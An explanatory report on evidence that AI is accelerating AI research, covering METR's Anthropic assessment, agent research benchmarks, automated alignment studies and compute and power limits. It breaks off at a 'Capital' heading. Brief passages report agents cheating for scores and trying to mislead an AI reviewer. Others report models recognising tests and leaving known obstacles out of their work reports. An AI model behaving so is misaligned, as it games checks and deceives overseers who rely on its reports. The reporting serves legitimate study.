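Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15. If the developer leaves the five that AI speeds up out of the study, the trial will show no effect. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before METR assigns any.

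Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once. Someone who finishes three one-hour tasks together in 90 minutes has doubled their output, yet a record of each task's duration would show a 50% slowdown.

METR now considers the trial design unreliable and is exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. The refusals show that developers expect AI to help them a lot, but they are weak evidence of how much it helps, since developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

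### Faster training code

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026.

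Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher could achieve a 4-fold speed-up in four to eight hours. Researchers might achieve a larger speed-up with more time.

The test is useful for comparing models because the task stays the same, but Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. If a company's own training code is already 40 times as fast as the starting code, a version 52 times as fast as the starting code would be only 1.3 times as fast as the company's.

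The task also leaves out much of what makes research slow. A timer gives an exact score soon after each attempt, so the model can try many changes and keep the best. With the correctness checks, nobody has to judge whether a change was a good idea. By contrast, the benefits of a new pre-training method may show up only in large, expensive runs.

Automatic scores can mislead even in ordinary programming. SWE-bench is a test built from real bug reports. A METR note linked in the *Progress Report* found that many code changes that pass the test's automatic checks wouldn't be good enough to merge into the project.

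Models have also become good at reproducing published research. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic reports that scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. CORE-Bench doesn't test original research, because the human researchers had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and found the answer.

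### Two unpublished research questions

Some developers have tested agents on whole research projects by sending AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. Such results depend heavily on luck. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

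In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written the submissions to grade what it wrote. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving a different kind of data from before. The researchers' own answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up.

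Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers fixed. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't resolve.

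The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, but neither paper made much progress on its question.

The agents had started well, with hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas. They then tested those ideas on small data sets, some handmade or artificially generated, and dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The author who graded the paper called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

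More criticism didn't help. The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the authors later raised, and agents reviewing their own papers never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them.

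Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that AI had written the papers they graded, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Still, some faults were hard to dispute. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15. The results are good evidence about models available in mid-2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

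### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents invent their own training methods for ten alignment problems, but scored the results with benchmarks chosen in advance. The problems included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

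For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a short paper proposing a method, and train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received a score and posted the result where the other agents could read it.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and perfect performance. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

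Scores rose on all ten problems. For each one, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These people proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost roughly $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

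The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as equal. The people couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents made about 150 scored attempts at each problem, while people contributed about four ideas. Some of the agents' advantage must come from picking the best of so many noisy results. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. A fairer test would give people the same chips and as many attempts.

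The study suggests that agents can do without a human's first idea when the scoring is good. Thirty runs that started from a human proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents still relied on published work, which was the basis for the approach used in 98% of their methods on sycophancy. In a single comparison, removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%.

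Anthropic had reported an even larger difference between agents and people in April 2026. Agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

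In one experiment on a model of that kind, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated test of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a model can already do useful work on its successor, at least when people supply the tests. Chen and colleagues measured only those ten problems and didn't try to make the successor more capable.

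Agents working towards a score may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, counting only cheating that the monitor caught. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. The study did not report any methods from these attempts.

### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

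OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels: High, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical, which could create unprecedented new ones. In AI self-improvement, one of the framework's three main categories, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

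None of the GPT-5.6 models reached that level in July 2026, according to OpenAI. When the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it rated the model High, a first for a model released outside the company. thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests it used:

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Read the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Identifying the cause |
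| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip | The same output in less time |
| NanoGPT | Change how a small language model trains | Reaching a set accuracy sooner |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Train an existing model further, on a fixed budget | Better results on a given task |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from competition data | Accurate predictions on unseen data |

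Each of these tests has a clear goal, and none requires the model to choose a research question, though debugging a failed experiment takes some interpretation. They cover a wider range of work than Anthropic's speed test, but they don't measure how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers, which is what the threshold describes. The rating therefore depends partly on OpenAI's judgement of how test results relate to everyday research. thezvi finds the tests too limited to give a full picture on their own, but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

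The NanoGPT result was a huge jump, in thezvi's view, but some other scores fell. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol didn't reach the High threshold, although it scored very close to Astra on OpenAI's version of the capability index. Two models with nearly the same general score can evidently differ in how well they do research tasks, or at least fall on different sides of a threshold.

Researchers also have reasons to be careful about relying on Astra's work. OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so its behaviour in tests may be a worse guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A researcher who delegates an experiment needs to know about those obstacles to judge the result.

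### Choosing questions and judging results

Agents have done best on tasks where a program can quickly score each attempt. They have done much worse when they had to judge whether an idea deserved more work or whether the evidence supported a conclusion. Anthropic has tried to test this kind of judgment, which is harder to measure.

Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models only the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

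With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test also favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments where the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one decision in ten, these figures imply that Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 24% of the time overall. Its suggestions could still help a researcher who can recognise when they are better.

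How much this weakness slows AI progress depends on how much AI research can be clearly scored. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at much of that work.

The training experiments described earlier give mixed support for this view. The MIT team estimated that one major idea, the transformer, accounted for most of the efficiency gain. But Patel and Han found that better data saved more compute than better model designs. Filtering or rewriting data is also easier to turn into a series of scored experiments. Agents could therefore speed up progress a lot for several years while people still make the rarest and most valuable discoveries. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

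Developers might also find a way to score open-ended research. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use reinforcement learning to train agents to write better papers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but both papers in their test were bad, so they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers had recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

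Training AI agents to satisfy an unreliable reviewer could make their mistakes harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive. The number of finished papers could then rise much faster than reliable knowledge.

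## Records and studies from inside AI companies

Tests measure what AI agents can do on selected tasks. Whether the agents help a company finish its next model sooner depends on how its staff use them, and only the company has records of that use. Until late 2026, outsiders relied mostly on what companies chose to publish. METR then spent eleven weeks examining data inside Anthropic.

### What METR could see

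METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data. It covers benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in efficiency, growth in training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, code records and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which covered a wide range of subjects but left out the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered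 too sensitive. METR was therefore free to reach its own conclusions, but it depended on Anthropic for the evidence.

### How much faster the index grew

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

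The recent trend covers only a year, so each new model affects it a lot. The three unreleased models that METR saw (Models 2, 3 and 4) finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Their scores don't show a huge lead over public models. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

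The confidence interval doesn't include all the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. When METR varied the method, benchmarks and models, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that nearly every version gave an estimate of around 2.

METR's overall judgement is about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, relative to a baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. Most METR staff on the project share this judgement, though disagreement remains among them.

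They had good reason to expect a smaller number. Improvements get harder to find, and much of past progress came from growth in compute, which AI assistance does little to speed up in the short run. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve much more than twice as fast. For example, if compute growth and better methods each supplied half of the earlier pace, as Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest, compute would still supply 0.5 of the old pace. Methods would have to supply 1.4 to reach a total of 1.9, which is 2.8 times what they supplied before. A total of 1.3 would require methods to improve 1.6 times as fast, and a total of 3 would require 5 times.

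### From a bend in a trend to its cause

To find out why the line became steeper, METR had to look for an input that changed at about the right time, by a large enough amount and for long enough to explain a year of faster growth.

Training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic uses more of it each year, but the earlier trend already included steady growth in compute. Compute could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster than before, and METR is confident that this wasn't the cause. A burst of hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that none of these could explain why it lasted so long.

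AI assistance fits better, because the line gets steeper at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and Anthropic's use of Claude has grown since. One researcher said people had found very promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones worked. Researchers in several parts of the training process also reported early signs of Claude doing major research on its own.

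METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If that figure is exact, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace (from 1 to 1.9), and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. This arithmetic assumes that the causes act separately, which may be wrong. For example, more compute for experiments is more useful to a company whose agents can run experiments overnight.

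METR considers the 80% figure substantially uncertain. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, just when the line became steeper, which weakens the timing as evidence for AI's role. Continued acceleration after those other causes had faded would be better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the data needed to check for it.

### Explanations that need less help from AI

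Another possible explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) sped up progress at OpenAI and then, a year later, at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

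If this is right, progress can double in speed with little help from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move compute from pre-training to RL while the total grows at its usual rate. METR could have looked for such a shift because it saw separate figures for different kinds of training, but its readers can't check for one.

More data should help separate the two explanations. If the cause was a one-off boost from RL, Anthropic's scores should continue along a straight, steeper line, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless ideas get harder to find at the same rate. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, which favours AI assistance, but this evidence covers a very short period.

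Rodriguez describes a different reading from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On the scale above, that is 21 points a year instead of 29, so the jump would account for most of the other 8 points in the first year. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos fits the scores quite well if progress is 1.63 times as fast as before.

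Both readings still include some acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main evidence overall. METR also says the redacted material made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair answer to the claim that METR misread one graph, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see.

Anthropic might also have been catching up, in which case its own record would exaggerate how fast the frontier is moving. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR raises another possibility, that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals did, which would make the rivals' scores misleading instead.

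The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check this with public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Catching up would also be a poor explanation for another year of fast growth at a company that has already reached the front.

### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

METR may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, relying on easily checked tasks, and using an unusually slow baseline. The baseline alone could matter a great deal. If the normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent pace of 29 points would be only 1.45 times as fast as normal.

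It also lists reasons why the estimate may be too low. Some growth rates may have risen again too recently to show clearly in the trend, and further automation of research could speed up progress more. The index has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

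METR tentatively found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, and according to Rodriguez it can't rule out much faster progress within six months. The absence of a bottleneck at Anthropic doesn't settle the dispute over fixed hardware, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the study. Its researchers may have had enough chips for their experiments in 2026 but could still run short if AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand while the number of chips stayed the same.

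### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The public version includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can check whether a line through the AECI scores is really steeper, but not how fast Anthropic's training methods improved, how it divided its compute, or whether the evidence for a lack of bottlenecks is convincing. METR, which saw the evidence, says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

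Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

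Some reasons to trust METR's judgement don't depend on seeing the evidence. According to thezvi, the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it changed its mind because of what it saw. Its conclusions also contradict what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier. But trusting the team doesn't replace a check by a second team with the same access, especially when the original team disagrees about what the data mean.

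### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to show further improvement.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in its private report was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development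 amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets its warning threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a company that treats 2 as an exact line can stay below it for a long time through small choices in the analysis.

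Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Rodriguez reports that a later filing for its stock market listing said the company had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Crossing it is still far from having a model that improves itself unaided. On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future", according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

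### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in their judgement could affect the trend.

The change is probably too large to be explained by moderate rating errors, but it doesn't translate directly into speed. If the index measured shares of the work people used to do, and supervision took no time, staff would have to do only 74% of the old work and could get through 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. Supervision does take time, which would lower that figure, while Claude's help with the remaining 74% would raise it.

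The share could also rise without saving anyone time. If agents run many experiments that nobody would have run otherwise, Claude leads a larger part of the total even though people do as much as before. Those experiments might be very useful or hardly useful at all. The index is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is handing over more work than it is of how much faster its research goes.

### Eight times as much code

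Anthropic's code figures are more concrete. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) gives a later figure of more than 90%. Engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. On Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody outside the company has audited these numbers.

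The share of code that AI writes is not very informative by itself. If the total amount of code rises eightfold and Claude writes 80% of it, people still write 1.6 times as much as before. The total is more informative, but Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research productivity. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, then applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

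A simple model shows how such an inference works. Suppose coding takes a share s of a researcher's time, and output is code^s × other work^(1−s). In this model, researchers still spend the same share of their time on coding when it gets faster, so eight times as much code means that coding is eight times as fast, and total output rises by a factor of 8^s. Output rises 2.8-fold if coding takes half of a researcher's time, and doubles if it takes a third.

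The result depends heavily on how valuable the extra code is. If eight times as much code is worth only twice as much as before, because much of it is repetitive or unimportant, a researcher who spends half their time coding becomes only 1.4 times as productive. Code takes so little effort to produce with agents that people probably use it for less valuable things, such as a chart they will look at once. Some of those things may still save time, but the extra code is less valuable per line.

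### More code than finished software

Evidence from other companies supports this caution. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

So 2.8 times as much coding went with 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work (2.8^0.255 is 1.3, and 8^0.255 is 1.7). This comparison is very rough. A software company has to test, approve and market a release, whereas a researcher may need code only to run an experiment once. But research also has slow steps, such as waiting for training runs and interpreting the results.

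### What staff say about their productivity

Staff estimates are much higher than either calculation. Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold gain with the company's best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The numbers come from quick answers to informal Slack polls.

METR (2026) surveyed AI users and warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The survey asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produce. Gains in the two can differ a lot. For example, someone who finishes three tasks in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but if the two extra tasks are each worth half as much as the first, the value has only doubled.

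METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling of the company's pace, because research also needs compute and part of the improvement in models comes from growth in training compute. The table shows the overall pace for different gains in staff productivity, again assuming that compute growth supplied half of the earlier pace. It uses the two labour weights from the estimates of research returns, one third and 0.6.

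| Gain in staff productivity | Overall pace if labour has a weight of one third | Overall pace if labour has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the lower bound in Kwa's models) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 times (staff estimate, spring 2026) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 times (staff using Mythos 5) | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 times (staff estimate, October 2026) | 1.6 | 2.7 |

For example, a 12-fold gain with a weight of one third multiplies research effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. Methods then contribute 1.15 times the old pace and compute growth contributes 0.5 times, for a total of about 1.6 times.

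The surveys are therefore consistent with a doubling, as METR found, but also with a much smaller or larger acceleration. The table also shows that if staff are only two or three times as productive, AI assistance is probably too weak to have caused most of a 1.9-fold acceleration, and something else must have contributed more than METR thinks. Either the gains are well above Kwa's lower bound, or labour matters more in research than these weights suggest, or the index overstates how fast the models are improving.

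### OpenAI's records of research tasks

OpenAI has published more about how its agents perform on real work, while Anthropic has allowed closer scrutiny of its models' progress. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

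Naam relies on OpenAI's and Google's records because Anthropic hasn't released similarly detailed data. His finding that OpenAI's agents improved slowly on real tasks between June and October 2026 seems to conflict with METR's account of Anthropic.

METR and Naam can both be right, because they measure different things at different companies. METR measured how fast new models improve, mostly on well-specified tasks, while Naam looks at how long a task people can give a model and still expect it to succeed 80% of the time. A model could help a researcher try ten ideas in a day and still need help with most tasks that take an afternoon.

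The choice of tasks may also hide some of the improvement. When staff get a better model, they tend to give it harder work, such as a vague problem instead of a clear one. Its success rate can then stay level even though it would do much better on last year's tasks. To separate the model's improvement from the change in tasks, OpenAI could run its older and newer models on the same sample of real requests and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

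## Limits set by chips, power, time, data and deliberate pauses

METR tentatively found no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. Outsiders can still estimate several limits from public information such as chip sales, satellite images of building sites and the speed of signals in optical fibre.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for 2030

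In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run possible by 2030 if a developer were willing to pay for it. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each resource would allow on its own.

| Resource | Largest run possible in 2030 (FLOP) |
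|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

Training compute has kept to this schedule, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, and fourfold yearly growth gives 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, which is Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. At the same rate, a training run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around late 2029. Epoch AI's later study *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for a slowdown,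 and the automation of research as a reason growth might speed up.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside it to supply data. In 2024, supply was limited by the capacity to make this memory and package it with the processor. Making the processors was much less of a constraint, since that year's expected output of Nvidia's H100 chip needed only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, which manufactures them. Packaging plants need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff, so extra money doesn't raise output immediately. Memory has since become the main expense, at nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

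Analysts total different AI chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million in January 2026. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Part of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

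A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100 chips. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million for one developer to have enough. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028.

The assumed share now looks too high for most developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A developer with 8% would need a world stock of 250 million chips, which would take until early 2029 to reach. Chip supply is therefore still on course if the developer can use nearly all its chips for one training run. That may be difficult, because Epoch AI found in May 2026 that customers' demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

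Developers can get more from the chips they have. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory and better software could both have contributed to the difference.

### Power and construction

Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. The projected run for 2030 uses 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the work done per unit of energy, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). That is 0.5% of US generating capacity, but even an aluminium smelter seldom uses much more than 1 GW.

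Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle as the largest site in November 2026, with an estimated 1,037 MW for computing hardware. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth, bringing the total to about 1.2 GW, a fifth of the 6 GW that the 2030 run would need. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would reach 6 GW in autumn 2028.

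Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest project that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 MW of computing hardware in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would require about 3,600 MW. Developers still have some time to start or enlarge other sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

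Energy efficiency has improved faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a slower doubling time of nine months for leading systems. Electrical power has grown 2.3-fold a year, so computing per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year, compared with the 1.28-fold that the 2024 study expected from more efficient chips.

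The main difficulty with power is how long it takes to get. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but a new transmission line typically takes about ten, a connection to the American grid about five, and a transformer up to two. Epoch AI calculated that even if developers had to pay for all the new power stations, power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. Software can help by splitting a training run between sites on different grids. Epoch AI's best guess was that the best-resourced American company could get about 8 GW this way by 2030.

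### Capital

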